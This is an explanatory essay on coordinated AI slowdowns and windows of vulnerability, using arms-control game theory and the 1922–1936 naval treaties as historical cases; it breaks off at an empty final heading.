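# Coordinated slowdowns and windows of vulnerability

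## What is a window of vulnerability, and how could a slowdown open one?

A coordinated slowdown is an agreement by two or more rivals to stop or slow the development of a technology. States have signed such agreements on battleships, nuclear missiles and biological weapons, and a growing number of people now want one for artificial intelligence. The parties sign to lower a danger they share. But a party that keeps its word gives up progress, and if a rival carries on in secret, the honest party can end up weaker than if nobody had signed.

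The problem became practical for AI in 2026. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a globally coordinated way to pause. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the U.S. government to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the signatories accept that competition prevents any one company from slowing alone, and that American officials have the same concern about competition with China.

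### Windows, pauses and breakouts

The phrase "window of vulnerability" comes from the Cold War. In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera dates this use of "window" to the 1970s and explains it as a period when a state's relative strength is falling or about to fall. For agreements that limit a technology, it is more useful to define the term slightly differently, as a period when one side could gain a lasting advantage by acting before the other can respond.

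In the most famous case, many Americans in the 1970s feared that Soviet intercontinental missiles would soon be able to destroy US missiles in their silos. Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), found that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet force and that the window never existed. Van Evera argues that real windows are rare in modern history, but that leaders often believe in false ones and go to war over them. An agreement can therefore do harm by opening a real window or by leaving a party unable to tell that there is none.

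Slowdowns come in several forms. A pause is a full stop to advances in capability, either for a set time or until the parties meet some condition. A moratorium is a pause that governments formally impose, often with a condition for lifting it instead of an end date. Under staged scaling, development continues in agreed steps, and the parties take each step only after satisfying a safety condition. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a scheme of roughly this last kind, in which the parties gradually raise a ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI system. He points out that even a low ceiling would not be a pause, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the systems trained under it.

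Breakout means leaving or violating an agreement to gain a decisive advantage before others react. Most violations are not breakouts. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that the risk from a violation depends on both its chance of success and the size of its consequences, so an easy but trivial violation poses little risk. Its example is a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear bombs. Proponents of the ban would have accepted inspections that could miss secret production of up to one per cent of the US stockpile a year. That was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, but it would hardly have upset the military balance because existing arsenals were so large. (Harold Brown, a former US defense secretary, doubted that any president could publicly defend such a standard.) Where existing stocks are small, a much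 smaller violation can be a breakout.

### The timing condition

Breakout time runs from the start of a violation to the point at which it yields the forbidden capability. The response window is the time within which the other side must detect and answer the violation for the answer to matter. In the simplest case the two are equal, since an answer that arrives after the violator has the capability arrives too late. That gives the basic safety condition:

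detection time + reaction time < breakout time

Suppose inspectors need 4 months to notice a secret programme, and the government they report to needs another 3 to respond effectively, such as by restarting its own programme. The response then takes effect after 7 months. If the violator needs 12 months to finish (the breakout time), this leaves 5 months to spare. If the breakout time is 6 months, the violator finishes a month before the response takes effect. Cheaper equipment or a newly published method could shorten the breakout time in this way without anybody breaking a rule. To repair the agreement, the parties could cut detection time to 2 months, so that the response takes effect after 5, or they could roll back what they permit, so that a violator has more left to do.

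Relative speed is what counts. Van Evera makes this point about surprise attack, which works when the attack is faster than the victim's warning. In 1950 China needed weeks to prepare its attack on American forces in Korea, but still achieved surprise because American warning was slower. Soviet missiles could later have reached US bomber bases in half an hour, but warning would have given the bombers time to escape.

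Reacting to a violation in time can be harder than detecting it, but gets less attention. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains from cheating to outweigh the consequences. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, adds that the injured government must first persuade its allies and its own public that the evidence is sound, and that allies have often doubted American evidence. Any delay in persuading them reduces the time left to respond.

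The problem is easiest to see when a country violates an agreement openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) notes that methods for detecting covert violations do nothing to prevent overt ones. (Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.) When a country announces that it is leaving, detection time is zero, and the outcome depends on whether the other countries can react within the breakout time.

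Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds the same condition into a model of two AI powers, a leader and a follower. He replaces breakout time with the time the follower would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. He adds that the leader is exposed for the detection and reaction time or for the remainder of the pause, whichever is shorter. If the follower starts cheating two months before a scheduled restart, the leader is exposed for two months at most.

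### Four dates at which a window can open

The first danger comes before any limit applies. If an agreement will freeze each side at the level it has reached, both have a reason to build as fast as they can during negotiations. Long negotiations can therefore accelerate the buildup they are meant to slow, and the agreement then locks in the advantage of whichever side built faster.

While the limits hold, the danger is that someone advances secretly. The timing condition applies most directly to this case. A margin that looked comfortable at signing can shrink, because breakout time may fall even if the treaty doesn't change.

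A third window can open when one side suspects a violation, perhaps because of an ambiguous satellite image or an unexplained load on a power grid. Waiting for better evidence uses up the time it has to respond, but restarting its programme over a false alarm destroys a working agreement. Inspection cannot remove the doubt entirely because, as the SIPRI chapter explains, monitoring can in principle prove a violation but can never prove that there are none. If the suspicious side restarts, it gives the other side a reason to do the same. The suspicious side may also consider a preventive attack, on the logic that Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up as "better now than later".

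Suspicion can also change which side wants to act first. Van Evera distinguishes a shift in power, which tempts only the declining side to act early, from a first-move advantage, which tempts both. A secret advance begins as a shift in power, because the cheating side is gaining power and wants to be left alone. Once it learns that its rival is suspicious and may strike, it also has a reason to strike first.

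The last date is the end of the agreement. Finke writes that a fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but that developers who expect no renewal could spend the final period preparing to expand. They would then all race from the same starting point, possibly with an overhang, meaning unused capacity that allows very fast progress once the limits end. Raising the limits in steps would spread that progress over a longer period.

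Withdrawing from an agreement before it ends also raises a timing problem. Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that a party can leave before a country outside the agreement can build enough to catch up. The remaining parties would therefore get only four months' warning. A longer notice period would protect them better, but it would also delay a party that had a good reason to leave.

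### Why a party might use a window, or leave it alone

A window gives a rival an opportunity, but whether the rival wants to take it depends on how much it values each outcome. Two simple games frame most of the debate. In the tables below, A and B each choose to pause or advance. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are illustrative.

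The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A advances | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by advancing and 3 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 2 by advancing and 1 by pausing. The same is true for B, so each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both advance and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 from a mutual pause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general order of the payoffs, from highest to lowest, as the temptation to cheat, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment when both cheat, and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone.

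Now raise the value of a mutual pause from 3 to 5, perhaps because both sides have come to think that the technology could kill them, and leave everything else as it was. The game becomes a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to leave their posts for a hare:

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| A advances | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

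Neither side gains any longer by cheating on a partner who cooperates. The two stable outcomes are a mutual pause and a mutual race, and which one occurs depends on how confident each side is that the other will pause. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to pause. If pausing alone is disastrous for A, worth -3 instead of 1, the required confidence rises to 83 per cent. This matches a general finding in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm. A window of vulnerability increases that harm, so it can wreck an agreement even between parties who both want to keep it.

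Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can give both sides a reason to cooperate. Suppose the two sides play the first game repeatedly, and each pauses until the other cheats, then advances in every later round. Cheating gains 1 point now (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3), so it brings no net gain as long as the chance of another round is always at least one half. The mathematician John Nash saw this in the early 1950s, in comments on an experiment in which two people played the game a hundred times. He also saw that cooperation breaks down if both sides know the number of rounds. Both cheat in the last round because cheating can't be punished in a later one. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A slowdown with a firm expiry date has some of the same weakness.

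Repeated play can sustain cooperation only if two further conditions hold. The players must be able to tell cooperation from cheating, as Oye (1985) stresses in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, and the victim must still be able to punish the cheater afterward. Breakout threatens the second condition. If one successful violation gives the cheater a lasting advantage, there are no later rounds in which the victim can punish the cheater.

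A response that arrives in time keeps that future open, and the first table shows how reliable it has to be. Suppose a timely response returns both sides to the race, which is worth 2 to the cheat, while a late one leaves the cheat with 4. Cheating is then worth less on average than the 3 from a mutual pause only if the chance of a timely response is above one half. If a mutual pause is worth just 2.2, barely more than racing, the chance must be above 90 per cent. Iklé objected to responses that merely restore the old balance for this reason, and Roberts quotes his summary of the cheat's view: "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé thought punishment that went beyond restoring the balance would deter better. The payoffs in this example support that view, since if a timely response leaves the cheat with 0, a chance above 25 per cent is enough to protect a pause worth 3. But punishment also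 harms the side that inflicts it, and a rival may doubt that it will come.

### Compared with racing

These risks should be compared with those of racing, which can also open windows of vulnerability. In a race, nobody has promised to stop, so nobody has a treaty right to inspect, and others may discover a rival's sudden advance only when the rival uses it. The side that is falling behind may also think it is losing its last chance to act. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a game model of two powers seeking superintelligence and find that the temptation to speed up and cut corners on safety is strongest when the two are almost level.

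A slowdown can shrink these windows, move them or add to them. It shrinks them if inspectors cut detection time, or if lower permitted levels lengthen breakout time. It moves them if the rivals stop today and resume racing in five years, which may still be worthwhile if they learn to build the technology more safely in the meantime. It adds to them if the compliant side lets its own programme lapse, because a team that has to reassemble takes longer to react than one that never stopped.

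Racing can also cause harm through an accident or a loss of control, even if no rival exploits a window. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a game. In any single round, two unsafe players earn 2 points each, while two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two safe players can each expect 59 points, and two unsafe players can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Two safe players therefore expect more than two unsafe ones once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent.

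The numbers are larger in Gan's model, where the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race and 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months while safety research continues. The inputs are assumptions from a scenario, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. The benefit also depends heavily on what happens after the pause. With a 24-month pause, the risk is 7 per cent if the danger ends when the first country completes its AI programme, but 79 per cent if the second country still goes on to complete its own.

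## Why might a state strike first when an agreement would serve both sides?

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Both would be better off with a deal that gave each side what it could expect to win by fighting, plus a share of what the fighting would have destroyed. Yet states sometimes attack rivals they could have settled with, in some cases because they think they must act before it is too late. Theorists explain this mainly by the fear of being attacked first and by the lack of anyone to enforce promises between states. An agreement to limit a technology can ease or worsen either problem.

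### The fear of being struck first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper, the economist Thomas Schelling asked how two sides that both want peace could frighten each other into war. In the version published in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), his example is a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and each further thought of this kind is another reason to shoot first.

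Intuitively, two sides' small fears of attack can build on each other. Schelling tried to derive this from rational choice, but his first attempt failed. He valued peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, being the victim of one at -0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. He then gave each side a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent, a side that waits gets 1 four times in five and -0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.7. A side that attacks gets 0.5 four times in five and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.4. Each side therefore does better by waiting, and because each can work out that the other will reach the same conclusion, neither has reason to fear more than the original 20 per cent chance of attack.

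If the chance of an unprovoked attack is 60 per cent, waiting yields 0.1 on average and attacking yields 0.2, so both sides attack at once. In general, waiting is better if that chance is below 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. Fear adds nothing to the original risk until the chance exceeds this threshold, when war becomes certain.

Schelling produced the spiral by making the two men nervous, so that each becomes more likely to shoot as the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of attacking and adds half of whatever chance it sees in the other. Each side's chance rises to 7.5 per cent, then 8.75, then about 9.4, and levels off at 10 per cent, twice where it began. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the chance it sees, the chances level off at 50 per cent, and if each adds all of it, they never level off.

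Schelling found that warning systems can lead rational governments to act as if they were nervous. A warning system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will demand less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then faces more danger and lowers its own standard of evidence. Both end up with a higher risk of war than if they had agreed to react more slowly. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, since inspectors can count radars but can't observe how long a government will wait to be sure.

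In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) doubts that fear alone explains much. He argues that if both governments prefer peace, they should be able to reach it by talking, and he cites a 1989 article in which Robert Powell denied that any such spiral of fear exists between rational adversaries. Schelling's first model supports this view, but his warning-system model is harder to dismiss, because talking may not help much when a false alarm leaves only minutes to decide.

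### Why fewer weapons can be less stable

Schelling also argued that disarmament can make a surprise attack more tempting. In his account, deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. He supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its rival, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. The first two columns below give his figures, and the last follows from them.

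| Missiles allowed on each side | Missiles needed to leave the victim with fewer than 100 | Extra missiles a cheat would need |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 | a handful |
| 400 | just over 800 | just over 400 |
| 800 | just over 2,400 | just over 1,600 |

A state that cheated could hide a handful of missiles far more easily than 1,600. The arithmetic assumes that the attacker fires everything at once and can't see which targets it has already hit. Schelling called this duel "much too specialized" to make a strong case for arms races. He also reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving, so an agreement could cut numbers sharply if it also protected the remaining weapons.

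In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) extended the argument to total disarmament, which he wrote would not rule out a later arms race. He added that a race might be more violent the lower the level from which it started, because cheating matters more when there are few weapons. A dozen hidden warheads would hardly matter between two countries with thousands each, but could be decisive between two that had otherwise disarmed. He thought Americans had stayed calm about the first Soviet satellite because their existing arsenal was too large for any single advance to upset the balance.

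According to Schelling, supporters of abolition answered by citing history as evidence that people cannot live with weapons without eventually using them. He replied that if the world's institutions could disarm completely and prevent every later arms race, they might also be able to keep weapons without going to war. His objection to the double standard is fair, but it doesn't settle which risk is larger. Even a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war becomes an even chance over about 70 years, so a nuclear balance has to be very stable to be safer than an imperfect ban.

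A more practical reply is that disarmed countries would keep their knowledge and perhaps their factories, so if one country cheated, the others could rearm too. This works only if they can rearm before the cheater uses its lead, which is the timing condition again. Relying on rearmament also gives every country a reason to keep its factories ready and to start them early in a crisis.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

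Fearon asked why rational governments would accept the losses of war. Sometimes they misjudge each other, because each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. In 1904 Russia refused to compromise with Japan, believing that Japan would not dare attack. The Japanese government knew its forces were better than the Russians thought, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and Japan might have spoiled its plan by explaining how it intended to win.

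A commitment problem can also cause war, even when neither side is mistaken about anything. In such cases, a bargain would benefit both sides, but one cannot credibly promise to keep it. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. The victim would have no later chance to punish the cheat, as is also the case after a successful breakout.

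Whether states can agree not to attack each other depends on how much better an attacker does than a defender. Suppose each side would have a 65 per cent chance of winning if it struck first, and fighting would bring each a loss worth a tenth of the prize. Each then needs at least 55 per cent of the prize to leave the other alone, so no division can satisfy both. If the chance of winning is only 55 per cent, each needs 45 per cent, and a deal is possible. Fearon thinks that a first-strike advantage rarely rules out every possible deal. European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first in July 1914, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He argues that a first-strike advantage more often leaves fewer acceptable deals, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

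A preventive attack comes from a different problem with promises, which is that a country growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Fearon stresses that its declining rival attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't fear being attacked. German and Austrian leaders in 1914, for example, worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was strong.

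Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that pre-emptive and preventive attacks share one mechanism. A side that passes up the chance to strike first gives that chance to its rival, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Bargaining breaks down when the shift from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides would save by not fighting. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, and patient states expect to go on dividing it indefinitely, a shift of about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause war.

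### A two-period example

A simplified version of Fearon's model, with illustrative numbers, shows the effect of an agreement more clearly. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period settles the division in both. It destroys a share d of the prize, and the winner takes the rest. The declining side would win a war with probability p in the first period and p' in the second. The discount factor δ is the value today of 1 in the second period.

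By attacking now, the declining side can expect p(1 − d)(1 + δ). If it waits, the best it can hope for in the first period is the whole prize, 1. In the second period its stronger rival will offer only as much as it could win by fighting then, which is p'(1 − d). It therefore attacks if:

p(1 − d)(1 + δ) > 1 + δp'(1 − d)

Suppose the declining side has a p = 0.8 chance of winning a war now, war destroys a share d = 0.1 of what is at stake, and both sides value the future as much as the present (δ = 1). Attacking is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 over the two periods. If the declining side's chance of winning later falls to p' = 0.2, waiting is worth at most 1.18, so it attacks. If the chance falls only to p' = 0.6, waiting can be worth 1.54, so the rival can offer enough to prevent an attack. The rival can no longer do so once p' is below about 0.49.

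The war at p' = 0.2 is wasteful because it leaves 1.8 to share, when peace would leave 2. The rival would promise more of the second prize to avoid the war, but once it became strong it would have no reason to keep that promise.

Suppose the two sides agree to a slowdown that keeps the declining side's chance of winning at 0.8 if the rival complies. If the rival cheats, which happens with probability q, that chance falls to 0.2. Waiting is now worth 1 + 0.72(1 − q) + 0.18q, or 1.72 − 0.54q, and attacking is still worth 1.44, so attacking is the better choice once q exceeds about 0.52. If the rival were certain to pull ahead in a race, the declining side would have attacked without the agreement, so a slowdown removes a reason for war even when trust is poor. A slowdown adds a reason for war if the race would not have changed the balance and the agreement makes a hidden advance easier.

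That threshold is high, however, because it assumes that the rival cedes the whole first prize. If the rival cedes only 0.8 of it, in line with the current balance of power, attacking is the better choice once q exceeds about 0.15. The table gives the threshold under several changes, made one at a time.

| | Rival cedes the whole first prize | Rival cedes 0.8 of it |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.52 | 0.15 |
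| War destroys 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Cheating cuts the later chance of winning to 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Surprise raises the chance of winning now to 0.85 | 0.35 | 0 |

In the bottom right-hand case, attacking is the better choice even if nobody suspects cheating. If an agreement leaves the declining side only slightly better off than war would, even a slight suspicion of cheating could make war look better.

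Bargaining power also matters. Powell lets the declining side make the offers, so it keeps everything beyond what its rival could win by fighting. With the original numbers and the whole first prize, this assumption raises the threshold from 0.52 to about 0.70.

The example also assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard account never specifies how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection matters here because a state has much less reason to attack a rival that can recover. If the rival could lose the first war, rebuild and be just as strong in the second period, attacking would be worth 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90, less than the 1.18 from waiting.

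### When a rival can hide what it is building

So far q has been a fixed number, but a rival chooses whether to cheat. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government decides to make. In their model, if rivals can see such an investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and peace holds. If the investment can go undetected, a state may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Knowing this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence.

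The two-period example shows the same pattern when the rival cedes 0.8 of the first prize. An honest rival gets 0.2 now and 0.28 later, a total of 0.48. If it cheats openly, the declining side attacks, and the rival can expect only 0.36. If it cheats undetected, it gets 0.2 now and 0.82 later, a total of 1.02. The rival is therefore tempted to cheat almost entirely because it might be able to hide it.

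Because states can hide weapons programmes, a state that has none can still be attacked. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the Iraq War of 2003. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a commentary on their article in Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme.

Even imperfect inspection can help. Suppose the declining side thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, which is above the 15 per cent threshold for attacking. Inspectors who would detect cheating 80 per cent of the time, and who never raise false alarms, find nothing. The declining side's estimate then falls to about 8 per cent, and attacking is no longer worthwhile.

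Some uncertainty can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know in advance how power will shift and has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than standard models predict. A state may wait if it is unsure how far a rival's visible growth will go, but still attack if it suspects the rival has a hidden weapon.

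### Do states act on these windows?

Richard Ned Lebow titled a 1984 article *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* Historians and political scientists disagree on the answer. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon also cites Levy's conclusion that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. Taylor counted only wars, so his claim doesn't show how often a window closed without one.

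One such case is from 1953, when President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. In the letter, which Powell quotes, Eisenhower feared that this cost might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He thought the United States might then have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work and to have worried instead about paying for it forever. The United States kept paying for deterrence and did not attack the Soviet Union.

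The First World War is a less clear case. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in July 1914 partly because they expected Russia to grow stronger, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive probably didn't produce the war alone but made Berlin much more willing to risk it. In his account, Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 also involved a misjudgement about American willingness to fight a long war. If Van Evera is right that leaders often act on windows that aren't real, the danger is larger than true capabilities would suggest. This evidence suggests that a window makes leaders accept more risk rather than triggering war by itself.

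### What an agreement can change

Which weapons are limited matters at least as much as how many. Schelling wanted both sides to keep weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines, and to give up exposed ones that are useful only to whoever fires first. He also argued that a country can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise its rival, or by paying for the rival's warning system. In his first model, if a surprise attack succeeds only half the time, each side can tolerate a 75 per cent chance of an unprovoked attack before striking first, instead of 50 per cent.

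Reductions are also safer in small steps. A country that gives up weapons or strategic territory weakens its position in the next negotiation. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the refusal led to war. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which states never fight over such concessions as long as each one is small and shifts power only slightly. Powell calculates that fighting becomes certain only if one step moves the chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), the same threshold as for other shifts in power. A treaty that requires one large cut, or that ends on a date when one side is sure to surge ahead, could shift power that much even if neither side cheats.

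Compensation can offset a shift in power that the parties can't avoid. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from limiting its new strength, or transferring some of it, if that prevents an attack. European powers once did something similar when a country that gained territory let its rivals make gains too. An agreement that reduces military spending also weakens the motive that worried Eisenhower, although the savings shrink if each side has to keep a large force ready in case the other cheats.

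Schelling thought that inspection should both catch the guilty and let the innocent prove their innocence. Proving innocence matters most in a crisis, when two governments may both want to prove they have no plans to attack and have only hours to do so. He therefore recommended keeping more inspectors and equipment ready than an agreement needs in normal times.

But inspection can also create a window of vulnerability by revealing a temporary weakness. Hurricane winds once grounded a very large share of the B-36 bombers that the United States then mainly relied on for retaliation. A rival with inspectors at the airfields would have known that it had a few days to strike, while one that knew only that storms sometimes ground bombers could hardly have planned an attack around them.

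## Did the naval limits of 1922 to 1936 make war more likely?

From 1922 to 1936 the main naval powers limited their largest warships by treaty. Japan attacked the United States five years after the limits ended. Japanese planners put their navy at 70 to 75 per cent of the American one in 1941, and expected it to fall to 30 per cent or less by 1944. This looks like a preventive attack during a window of vulnerability that a coordinated slowdown had helped to create, but Japan was also at war in China and had just lost most of its oil supply, and the American fleet had for years been smaller than the treaties allowed.

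### The pause Germany refused

The idea of a pause in battleship building is older than the treaties. Between 1908 and 1912, Britain launched 29 capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) and Germany launched 17. The race itself created a window of vulnerability. Maurer (2014) describes British leaders' fear, during a crisis over Morocco in 1911, of a surprise attack on their fleet while it was scattered among its peacetime bases. Winston Churchill became First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, in October 1911 and later offered Germany a "naval holiday" three times.

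In March 1912 Churchill told Parliament that Britain would build two extra capital ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. If Germany instead dropped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. In March and October 1913 he offered to give up four British ships if Germany gave up two, which he reckoned would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. He wanted each government to watch what the other built and respond, without a treaty.

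Churchill argued in Hansard's *Mr Churchill's Statement* that naval strength is purely relative. A 30-knot ship has no more advantage over a 27-knot ship than a 20-knot ship has over a 17-knot one, but it costs perhaps twice as much. He said that no navy would lose anything if everyone stopped building for a year.

The German government was concerned with more than the relative number of ships. Langhorne (1971), in *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*, writes that Germany would accept naval restraint only in return for an unconditional promise of British neutrality, which the British cabinet could not give. German law also fixed the fleet's size and completion date, and a British naval attaché reported that retreating from either was "practically a constitutional impossibility". Maurer adds that Admiral Tirpitz, the navy secretary, feared the offer would encourage opponents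 of naval spending in the German parliament. A pause might also have put shipyard workers out of work.

Some Germans suspected a trick. In the speech proposing a year's pause, Churchill had admitted that British yards were congested and behind schedule. According to the Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913), German newspapers concluded that he wanted time for British yards to catch up, while German yards, which were short of work, would have to close. A British opposition member, in Hansard (1913), rejected the charge of trickery but thought the pause would hurt Britain. Britain had 16 modern battleships to Germany's 10 and was due to start four more to Germany's two, which would have raised the ratio from 1.60 to about 1.67. A pause would have given up that gain. Two rivals with different backlogs and building rates can therefore each suspect that the same pause favours the other.

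In April 1913, Papers Past's *Britain and Germany* reported that the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had publicly called the proposed naval holiday a step forward and said he would wait for concrete terms. Privately, according to Maurer, Berlin told its ambassador to discourage further mention of it. Tirpitz openly rejected the holiday in February 1914, and war broke out that summer with no naval limits in place. The fleets were not the main cause, since German leaders were by then more worried about Russia, but an unrestricted naval race had not prevented war either.

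### The bargain of 1922

After the First World War, a new naval arms race threatened between Britain, the United States and Japan. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* also mentions rising tension over China. Five powers signed a treaty in Washington in February 1922. The tonnages below come from the treaty's text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

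| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 10 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 10 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 6 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 3.3 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 3.3 |

The parties agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years from November 1921, with a few exceptions. They also scrapped many of their capital ships, including some still under construction. Each navy had six months to make its surplus ships unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them. Later battleships could not displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty would run until the end of 1936 and continue after then unless a party gave two years' notice.

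The three Pacific powers also agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. The United States accepted this limit for the Philippines and Guam but not for Hawaii. Japan accepted it for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island chains.

Japan had wanted a ratio of 10:7 with the United States rather than 10:6, and the difference mattered to both navies. Zimm, in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, explains that some Japanese strategists thought an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would pass that threshold at 10:6, where it would be 67 per cent stronger, but not at 10:7, where it would be 43 per cent stronger.

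American officers used a different rule, under which a fleet lost a tenth of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles from its main base. An American fleet of strength 10 would therefore arrive in the western Pacific with a strength of 7. It would only equal a Japanese fleet of strength 7, but it would be about 17 per cent stronger than one of strength 6, a margin the Americans considered barely adequate.

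By the same rule, the ban on new bases helped Japan more than the extra tonnage it failed to get would have. An American fleet fighting from a fully equipped base in the Philippines would have lost no strength to distance, and would have been 43 per cent stronger than Japan's fleet even if Japan had been allowed 7 tons for every 10 American tons.

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each party only had to tell the others when it started and finished a ship, and give its dimensions and displacement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this was enough because spies could reliably check the construction of capital ships. Broader arms limits, they argue, would have needed inspectors, whom Britain did not want to admit.

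Slow construction also helped, because a capital ship took about three years to build. If a rival noticed an illegal ship after a year and started its own, it would be one behind for about a year, which would hardly be decisive between fleets of ten or more.

### Cruisers, false weights and missing American ships

The limits pushed competition into the ships they did not cover. The Washington Treaty capped a cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit, and Hall (1982) finds that relations between Britain and the United States then reached their lowest point. This was the worst quarrel over naval limits in the 1920s, although neither country intended to fight the other.

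The London Treaty of 1930 closed most of the gap by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed Japan about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in these classes combined. The parties also agreed to start no replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. This extended the original ten-year halt to about fifteen years.

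Japan evaded the limits by understating the weight of its ships. Zimm writes that it listed the aircraft carriers *Hiryu* and *Soryu* at 10,500 tons each, when both exceeded 18,000. This hid at least 15,000 tons, almost a fifth of Japan's total allowance for carriers. Japan's *Nachi*-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by at least 1,000 tons and more likely by 3,000. Spies who can count hulls in a shipyard may still have trouble estimating their weight, so Coe and Vaynman's argument holds better for the number of capital ships than for the size of individual ships. These violations improved individual ships but didn't bring Japan close to the American total, so they were not a breakout.

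The United States helped Japan more by leaving part of its quota of cruisers and destroyers unused. According to Zimm, the ratio of American to Japanese overall tonnage was close to 10:7 by 1936. The Japanese navy thought it could win a war at that ratio, and had failed to get it for its battleships in 1922.

### How the limits ended

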